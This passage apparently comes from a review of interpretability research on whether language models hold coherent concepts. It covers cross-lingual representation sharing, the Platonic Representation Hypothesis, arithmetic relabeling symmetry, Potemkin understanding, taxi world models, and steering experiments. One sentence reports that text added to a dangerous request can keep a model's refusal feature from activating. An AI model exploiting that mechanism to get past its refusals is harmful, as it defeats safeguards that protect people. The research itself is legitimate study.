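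A model trained on ordinary English reached a perplexity of 21.9. A model trained on the same text, split evenly between the two clones, reached 26.1 in both, which is worse than the 25.3 of a model trained on only half the text in one language. The two clones' versions of a word also had almost unrelated embeddings, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02. So the model shared little between the clones, even though sharing would have been very efficient.

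The model shared more between the two clones when one made up 90% of the text, and the cosine similarity of matching words rose to 0.28. Perplexity in the rarer clone was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on the same amount of that language alone. A model trained only on that language would have needed about twice as much text to do as well.

The three versions of compression don't predict that a model will represent two equally common languages separately. The way the model learns may explain why it does. If one language dominates, the model builds machinery for it first, and the easiest way to improve at the rare language may be to connect it to that machinery. If both languages are common from the start, the model may build two sets of machinery at once. Schäfer and colleagues found some support for this in how training changed the weights. With the 90/10 split, training on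 a sentence and training on its clone changed the weights in fairly similar directions (a cosine of 0.53). With equal amounts of each language, the directions were mostly unrelated (0.07).

The researchers also changed the order of the text while keeping the total from each clone equal. One clone made up 90% of the text in the first half of training and 10% in the second half. Perplexity ended at 26.5 in that clone and 24.4 in the other, and the latter was lower than with an even mix throughout. But when they switched completely from one clone to the other, the model forgot the first and reached only 31.4 in the second, perhaps partly because the learning rate was lower by then.

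Lack of room seems to matter when there are many languages. With ten equally common clones, the model did as well in each as a single-language model trained on 1.7 times as much of it, whereas two equally common clones gave no benefit. But when one of the ten was dominant, the figure for the others rose to about 3.6. The effect of model size is harder to explain by lack of room. The rarer of two clones benefited more in an 11-million-parameter model than in the 85-million-parameter one, as expected if small models have to share, but it also benefited more in a model with about 300 million parameters.

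The results for English and French were less clear. French still benefited when it was the rarer language, but only slightly if the two languages had separate tokens. An uneven mix didn't make the model's states for a sentence and its translation more similar, and the benefit disappeared with longer training. Schäfer and colleagues therefore don't conclude that imbalance causes sharing between natural languages.

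Experiments on natural languages give better evidence that a model can reuse what it has already built. In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English and one other language in a controlled order. They tested for structural priming, in which reading one sentence makes another with the same structure more likely. For example, a Dutch sentence with the structure "the nurse sends a letter to the pilot" should raise the probability of that structure in English, relative to "the nurse sends the pilot a letter".

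Some models were trained only on their first language for the first half of training and only on their second for the rest. They lost much of their ability in the first language, yet in all the Dutch and Spanish models, sentences in the first language still primed sentences in the second. Sharing representations wasn't necessary to fit both languages into limited space, since the models were losing one of them. More likely, training on the second language reused grammatical mechanisms that had developed for the first.

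Priming was less reliable between English and Polish or Greek than between English and Dutch or Spanish, although the same amount of text was available for every language. Compression can explain this, because connecting a less similar language to shared machinery takes more capacity. Reuse can also explain it, because the existing machinery would fit a less similar language less well.

### Models that share no weights

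Two separately trained models can't save space by sharing representations, so if their representations still become similar, compression within one model isn't the reason. Dufter and Schütze report that earlier researchers found similar internal structure in BERT models each trained on a different language. GPT-2 and the Chinese model CPM also developed similar circuits for completing a sentence with the right name.

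Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that this is a general tendency, and that networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge towards a shared statistical model of the world that produced the data. They compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the pictures closest to it in the vision model, and for its caption, the captions closest to it in the language model. They counted how many of these neighbouring captions belonged to the neighbouring pictures. Better language models matched vision models more closely.

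Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for a model that has to do many tasks. A bigger model is more likely to find the best of them. Training also favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in bigger models. The second cause is almost the opposite of the claim that models share representations because they lack room, and the third is one of the versions of compression. Together they imply that larger models will be more alike, which fits the comparison of Claude models if the same reasoning applies to languages within a model.

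However, the matches are modest. The highest score was 0.16, on a scale where 1 means that all the neighbours match. Each item has ten neighbours, so the two models shared between one and two of them on average. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours per item in a sample of 1,024 pairs, so the similarity is above chance but far from complete.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the evidence for the hypothesis came from flaws in the measures. Similarity scores that compare the arrangement of all the items tend to rise as models get wider, even if the models are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best match is higher by chance.

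To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures 200 times or so and repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. This shows what score unrelated data would produce. If $s$ is the real score and $\tau$ is the level that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

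A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure. The correlation for matching neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations converge on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

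Later papers dispute how much this settles. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the score for the best match across many layers can remove a real trend, so the overall arrangement of models' representations may still be converging. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret.

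Some of the similarity may have little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights and only 0.612 between trained ones. Models with similar architectures process the same text in similar ways even before training. Gröger and colleagues found that this kind of score is inflated, but the comparison still shows why untrained models are a necessary control. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because representations also depend on the input data.

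Models in different languages partly agree about which meanings are neighbours, even though they share no weights. The two halves of a bilingual model might also arrange meanings in partly similar ways without pressure to compress, which casts doubt on compression as the full explanation for sharing. But similar arrangements aren't enough for a shared representation, because matching states in the two halves could still point in different directions.

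### Two languages for the same numbers

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) helps to separate these questions using small transformers trained on two artificial languages. Learning addition modulo 113 led the models to represent both languages in a shared subspace, but representations of the same number in the two languages aligned only when the models also learned to pick the larger of two numbers.

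The reason is that addition doesn't determine which number is which. Suppose someone secretly renames the numbers in one language. A function $\sigma$ gives the new name of each number when it is an input, and $\tau$ gives its new name when it is an answer. These can differ because the model has separate weights for reading and writing numbers. Nobody could detect the change from the sums if, for all $a$ and $b$,

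$$\tau(a+b)=\sigma(a)+\sigma(b)$$

with all arithmetic modulo 113. Setting $b=0$ gives $\tau(a)=\sigma(a)+\sigma(0)$. Replacing $\tau(a+b)$ accordingly and rearranging gives

$$\sigma(a+b)-\sigma(0)=\left[\sigma(a)-\sigma(0)\right]+\left[\sigma(b)-\sigma(0)\right]$$

So the function $g(x)=\sigma(x)-\sigma(0)$ turns sums into sums. Since every number is a sum of ones, $g(x)$ must be $x$ times $g(1)$. Writing $k$ for $g(1)$ and $\delta$ for $\sigma(0)$, the only possibilities are

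$$\sigma(x)=kx+\delta,\qquad \tau(x)=kx+2\delta$$

For example, let $k=2$ and $\delta=5$. The inputs 3 and 4 become 11 and 13, and the answer 7 becomes 24, which is still 11 + 13. The multiplier $k$ can take 112 values, since 0 would give every number the same name, and the shift $\delta$ can take 113. So 112 × 113 = 12,656 relabelings preserve addition, including the one that changes nothing.

Picking the larger number allows only that one. The condition is now

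$$\tau(\max(a,b))=\max(\sigma(a),\sigma(b))$$

When $a=b$, this reduces to $\tau(a)=\sigma(a)$, so each number must have the same new name as an input and as an answer. If $a$ is smaller than $b$, the new name of $a$ must also be smaller than that of $b$, so the renaming preserves the order of the numbers. The smallest number must therefore keep its name, as must the next smallest, and so on up to 112.

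Subtraction is an intermediate case. The shift cancels because $(ka+\delta)-(kb+\delta)=k(a-b)$, so an answer of zero always keeps its name, but other answers can still be multiplied by $k$.

### Testing the prediction

Riemenschneider and Frank trained 20 successful models on each of five combinations of tasks. The last two columns of the table show how well a classifier trained in one language recognised answers of 0 or 1 in the other (guessing gives 50%).

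| Training tasks | Possible relabelings | Answers fixed | Cosine | Recognises 0 | Recognises 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | None | 0.015 | 49.4% | 49.2% |
| Addition, taught as two tasks | 12,656 | None | 0.003 | 49.0% | 54.5% |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | 0 | −0.008 | 85.2% | 48.8% |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 0 | 0.039 | 80.8% | 52.1% |
| Addition and larger number | 1 | All | 0.843 | 77.8% | 77.2% |

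Teaching the model addition twice, as if it were two tasks, made no real difference, so extra practice doesn't align the numbers. Subtraction helped the classifier with 0 but not with 1, as the algebra predicts. The researchers got these results by further training the whole model, but they saw the same pattern when they trained only the classifier, so the alignment must have been in the model before the further training.

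They also tested the explanation without adding a task. In another set of addition models, they made each language use the same weights for a number as an input and as an answer. This forces $\sigma$ and $\tau$ to be equal, so $\delta = 2\delta$ and $\delta$ must be 0. A sum of zero should then still be read as zero in the other language. Each model allows two comparisons, one in each direction between its languages. In 35 of 40 comparisons, zero was the most common reading for sums equal to zero, up from 1 of 40 in the ordinary models.

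Removing the ambiguity makes alignment more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Of the 20 subtraction models, 11 matched zero in both directions and 9 in only one. In the direction that failed, the model usually matched zero with the same wrong number consistently.

The models that learned the larger number were also hard to train. Only 20 of 72 runs reached the required 98% accuracy on every task, though most of the rest fell just short. Removing eight random directions from these models' final states lowered their accuracy by 23 percentage points, compared with almost nothing in the addition models, so the extra task seems to have changed how they store answers in general, and not only their relabelings. The results for zero are better evidence for the explanation, because there the explanation predicts which single number will align.

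### What remains for compression to explain

In all five conditions, the two languages shared most of their answer directions, with an overlap of 0.86 to 0.94. Directions from separately trained models overlapped no more than random directions would. In the addition models, each language depended on the other's directions, but removing directions found in a separate model had almost no effect. Compression could explain this kind of sharing.

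A lack of room probably doesn't explain why the languages share representations. The answers in each language took up about 8 to 10 of the 128 available dimensions, so the model had plenty of room to keep the languages apart. The strong weight decay used in training makes it more plausible that training favored simple solutions. The languages might also share directions just because they pass through the same layers. Riemenschneider and Frank didn't vary the model's size or the weight decay, so their experiment can't separate these explanations.

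Compression can't explain which numbers align. Each language has its own weights for its tokens, and a model needs the same number of weights whichever of the 12,656 relabelings it uses, so matching 7 with 7 takes as many weights as matching 7 with 24. Information about how the numbers relate to each other determines which ones align. In natural languages, such information might come from the many relations that a word like "small" has to other words.

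The two explanations make different predictions about rare languages. If compression is the cause, rare languages should rely on shared features the most, because a model has too little capacity to give them separate ones. Riemenschneider and Frank expect rare languages and rarely mentioned things to align less reliably, because the training data contains too few of their relations for the model to match them with their counterparts. Both could be true if rare languages use the shared features but activate them less reliably. That would fit the Gemma features that responded to English and Russian sentences but often not to the Serbian versions, though poor tokenization could also explain the difference.

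## Does a model that has a concept use it consistently?

A model may represent something well and use the representation in one task but not in another. Such inconsistency is the strongest evidence against coherent concepts, because a coherent concept has to control the model's output in more than one task.

### Claude's account of its own addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. When asked how it got 95, it describes the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Queloz and Beckmann point out that this method is sound but isn't the one Claude used. In people, the ability to do something and the ability to explain it usually go together, because the same principles guide both. Queloz and Beckmann call this cross-capacity integration, and Claude lacks it here.

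The mismatch is weak evidence either way about whether Claude has a concept of addition. Both methods give 95, and describing how to carry requires some knowledge of addition. Claude's mistake is about its own computation, which it had little chance to learn about because its training text contains many explanations of carrying and presumably none of its own two pathways. It would be more worrying if Claude explained a concept correctly and then misapplied it.

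### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for failures of that kind. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

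Their argument starts from how exams work. An exam can ask only a few questions, so it relies on people misunderstanding things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one question can expose the error. Let $f$ be an interpretation of a concept, which labels each relevant text as a correct or incorrect use, and let $f^*$ be the right interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that, for every interpretation $f$ a person might hold,

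$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation of the concept differs from the correct one, $f^*$. An exam written for people doesn't measure what such a model understands.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts, generate examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit a concept. The table shows how often the models made mistakes on concepts they had defined correctly. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a new query,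 judged which it was.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Disagreed with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

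(The paper doubles the figures in the first and last columns so that guessing would score 1. These are the plain error rates, for which guessing would give 50%.)

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting notions of the same concept. That fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which often rejected their own examples. It fits DeepSeek-R1 less well, which almost always agreed with itself but still failed about half of the editing tasks. DeepSeek-R1 may have applied one wrong notion consistently, or the editing tasks may have been harder than the self-check.

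The argument also assumes that people who can define these concepts can apply them. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that no one who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how people do on the same tasks. Some of the tasks leave room for disagreement, such as classifying psychological biases in posts from a Reddit forum, where the right answers were the judgements of behavioural scientists. However, models that had both defined a concept and classified several examples correctly did only modestly better on further examples than models that had only defined it.

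Rhyming may be difficult because a model writes one word at a time, so to rhyme well it may have to choose the last word of a line before starting the line. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku doing this. After a line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break. Suppressing them there and activating a feature for "green" changed the probabilities for the final word, while the same intervention at other tokens had no effect. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan. If GPT-4o sometimes fails to plan, it could have the concept of a rhyme and still write "soft".

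### The same question in two languages

A model can also use a concept correctly in one language but not in another. For example, it might name the capital of Kenya correctly in English and get it wrong in Arabic. This could happen because the Arabic question doesn't activate the features for Kenya, because the model has linked the country to its capital only in English, or because it finds the right city but fails to produce its Arabic name.

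The small models that Harrasse and colleagues studied seemed to have trouble both processing fragmented Arabic words and producing the right Arabic output.

Patching could locate the error in a larger model. If copying the English state for "Kenya" into the Arabic prompt corrected the answer, the error would come from recognising the country; otherwise, it would come from a later step.

### Four ways for sound machinery to fail

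Queloz and Beckmann reply that a wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks the right circuitry. On their account, a model understands what it is doing when sound circuitry controls its output, but a model can have that circuitry even when something else controls the output. They distinguish four problems, each of which should respond to a different intervention.

| Problem | What happens | What should help |
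|---|---|---|
| Dormant | The prompt doesn't activate the machinery | Activating it directly |
| Misapplied | The machinery runs on wrong information about the case | Correcting that information |
| Outvoted | Other mechanisms push harder for a different answer | Strengthening it or weakening its rivals |
| Short of computation | The model has to answer before it can finish | Letting it write out intermediate steps |

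A sound step can also lead into a faulty one, as when Llama adds months correctly and then names the wrong month.

As one example of dormancy, Queloz and Beckmann note that adding certain text to a dangerous request can keep a model from activating a feature that would normally make it refuse. They also describe an "orchestration gap", in which a model has the abilities it needs but doesn't coordinate them. As evidence, they cite an experiment by Venhoff and colleagues on models trained to reason in writing before they answer. The written reasoning consists of a small set of moves, such as planning, checking and backtracking, and the researchers found the internal signatures of these moves in the model before that training. They trained a simple classifier to pick the next move and nudged the earlier model's activity toward that move. This closed most of the gap between the two models, so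 the main thing the earlier one lacked was control over when to use moves it could already make.

Queloz and Beckmann apply the same reasoning to the Potemkin results, but they concede that behaviour alone can't show which of the four problems occurred, or whether the model lacked the mechanism altogether.

### Did the taxi model have a map?

The most detailed test of the reply comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024). In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, they trained transformers to predict a Manhattan taxi's next turn from its origin, destination and previous turns, on a map with 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes, one from slightly varied shortest routes and one from random walks.

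All three models almost always produced a legal turn. This is a weak test, because two places can allow the same next turn but different turns after it. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. The random-walk model scored 0.50, where 1 is perfect, and the other two scored 0.10 or less.

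The researchers also tested detours by overriding three quarters of the turns, each time substituting the legal turn that the model had ranked lowest. The random-walk model's share of valid rides fell from 99% to 51%, and the other models' shares fell to zero.

Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it contained impossible streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just random.

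In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the random-walk model's internal states there and subtracting the average over all intersections. On new rides, these directions identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

The researchers then changed the taxi's position only in the model's internal state. They subtracted the direction for its actual intersection and added the direction for another one, where a different turn led to the destination. In 200 trials, the model made the turn that suited the new position 93% of the time. It did so 8% of the time when they used random intersections, and never without the edit. The model also represents which streets connect the intersections. When the researchers added an intersection's direction and gave the model a move, the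 direction for the correct next intersection grew the most for 77% of streets.

The model fails because it stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, so activating one partly activates others. This does no harm as long as the signal for the taxi's true position is strong, but that signal weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of those on ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in a test with more distant destinations. When the signal is weak, a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model may make a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. These errors would follow a pattern, which may be why random errors didn't reproduce the distorted map.

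Beckmann and colleagues also explain the poor score on matching continuations. They examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same place. The model's state identified the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The model lost track of its position later, during the continuations.

If this diagnosis is right, keeping the position signal strong should repair the model. Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's direction after every move:

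| Test | Normal | Position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Matching continuations | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The repair eliminated about two thirds of the rides with illegal turns but only about a quarter of the failures on detours. Losing track of its position therefore explains a good part of the model's errors, but not all of them. The repair gives the model its position, which would help any navigator that had a map.

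The same method reliably identified far fewer intersections in the other two models, only 12.7% and 17.1%. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion looks right for these two models, even though both usually find a shortest route. Some doubt remains because Vafa and colleagues' own probes read the taxi's position correctly more than 90% of the time in both models on ordinary test rides.

More training might have helped all three. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that performance on this task generally hadn't levelled off after one pass through the training data, when Vafa and colleagues stopped. Beckmann and colleagues also tested a narrower random-walk model that succeeded on 77.5% of rides with detours. Its internal map was similar and scored no better overall, but the model used it more effectively, losing its position about a third as often.

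### Brackets and outvoted attention heads

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of outvoting. Seven models had to complete lines of code by closing one to four open brackets. Every model could close one or two, but GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, failed every problem with three or four.

Each attention head adds to the scores for the possible answers, so researchers can check how often a head's contribution favors the correct one. Most of the useful heads were reliable for only one number of brackets, but a few were reliable for several. In CodeLlama-7B, a Meta model for writing code, one head's contribution favored the correct answer almost every time, while the whole model was right 96% of the time.

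Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by reliability on one set of problems, then multiplied the output of the best ones by between 1.1 and 2 on new problems. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three-bracket and four-bracket problems. They strengthened the same heads whatever the right answer was, and the model still answered correctly when it needed to close only one or two brackets, so the heads weren't just pushing it towards longer answers.

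Even with this method, GPT-2 Small failed with four brackets, although its heads looked about as reliable as those of GPT-2 Medium, where the method succeeded. Rai and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They also acknowledge their artificial problems may exaggerate the effect.

Strengthening 30 attention heads left GPT-2 XL's accuracy on addition at 0% and raised Llama3-8B's only from 82.3% to 84.3%. If MLP neurons do most of the calculation, as Nikankin and colleagues found, there may be few heads that promote the correct answer, so strengthening heads would help little.

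### Logic and plausibility

Queloz and Beckmann also count logic as a case of outvoting, but the evidence is less clear. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) traces how GPT-2 Medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The early layers push the model towards B, which would repeat the first sentence. Some heads detect that B has occurred twice, another head suppresses it, and the model outputs C. When words for real things replace the letters, other heads that encode knowledge about the world also contribute.

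Kim and colleagues draw more cautious conclusions from their findings than Queloz and Beckmann do. They think the circuit carries over to other forms of argument but doesn't use abstract logical principles. A model can complete this argument just by suppressing a repeated term, which it could do without representing whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) offer a different explanation in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, which is that models, like people, confuse whether an argument is valid with whether its conclusion is plausible. They asked models to judge whether arguments were valid, regardless of whether the conclusions were true. Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of those with a false conclusion such as "Some dogs are cats". It also accepted about a third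 of the invalid arguments that had true conclusions.

Inside the models, Bertolazzi and colleagues found one direction that separates "valid" from "invalid" and another that separates "true" from "false". Their cosine similarity was about 0.5 to 0.6, far higher than the similarity between validity and two unrelated distinctions. Moving a state along the truth direction could also reverse a model's answer about validity. So the models' concepts of validity and truth may be partly mixed together. This would be a fault in the concepts themselves, since validity and truth are different, and strengthening a hidden logic circuit wouldn't fix it.

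The researchers tried to separate the two concepts by adding to the model's state the difference between its average state when it judges validity and its average state when it judges truth. In Qwen2.5-32B, the influence of plausibility on accuracy fell from 35 percentage points to 7, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, though they depended less on plausibility. If the model had a sound circuit for validity that plausibility merely overrode, reducing the influence of plausibility should have raised accuracy more.

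Writing out its reasoning helped the model much more, raising accuracy to 94.6% and reducing the influence of plausibility to 10 points. This suggests the model didn't have enough computation when it had to answer immediately. The directions for truth and validity stayed about as similar as before, so their overlap doesn't produce the bias by itself.

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a direction that points from the states behind biased answers to the states behind correct ones. Adding this direction to a model's states should reduce the bias. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, adding it gave the best balance of accuracy and bias in only four of eight models. Subtracting it worked best in two others, and neither helped in the remaining two.

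A more elaborate method raised accuracy by up to 15 points. It compared the model's state with stored states for valid and invalid arguments, then chose whether to add or subtract the direction. The state evidently contained information about validity even when the model didn't use it properly. But the comparison did part of the reasoning, so the gain doesn't show that the model contained a complete circuit for logic.

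### Could the replies be proved wrong?

A failed search can't refute the claim that a model has the right concept somewhere, but a claim about a particular component can be tested because it predicts which intervention should restore the right answer. A fair test requires researchers to choose the component using one set of problems, try the intervention on different problems, and compare its effect with that of a similar change to random components.

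Researchers who intervene on a model also have to avoid giving it the answer. The bracket experiment does this well, because strengthening a head by a fixed amount gives the model no information about the specific problem it is solving. Reinforcing the taxi's position does give the model such information, so the better evidence for a map is that the model chose suitable turns from positions the researchers had made up.

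Some of these tests had negative results. Strengthening attention heads didn't enable GPT-2 XL to add, and the search for a map largely failed in two of the three taxi models. The replies can therefore fail tests when researchers make them specific enough.

Nobody can yet say which reply, if any, applies to the Potemkin results, because Mancoridis and colleagues studied only what the models wrote. Several of their models have public weights, so researchers could take a concept that Llama 3.3 defines correctly but misapplies, and check whether the features it uses for the definition are also active when it makes the mistake. If they are inactive, activating them should correct the answer. Otherwise, researchers would have to look for a competing mechanism or a fault in a later step.

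The models in the Potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its error rates are a poor guide to current systems. Training models to reason before they answer may have removed some of the inconsistency, but the study's results are mixed. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, gave inconsistent judgments about its own examples in 1.5% of cases, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. In a second test, the models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. The grades were inconsistent with the answers 33% of the time for o3-mini and 23% of the time for GPT-4o.
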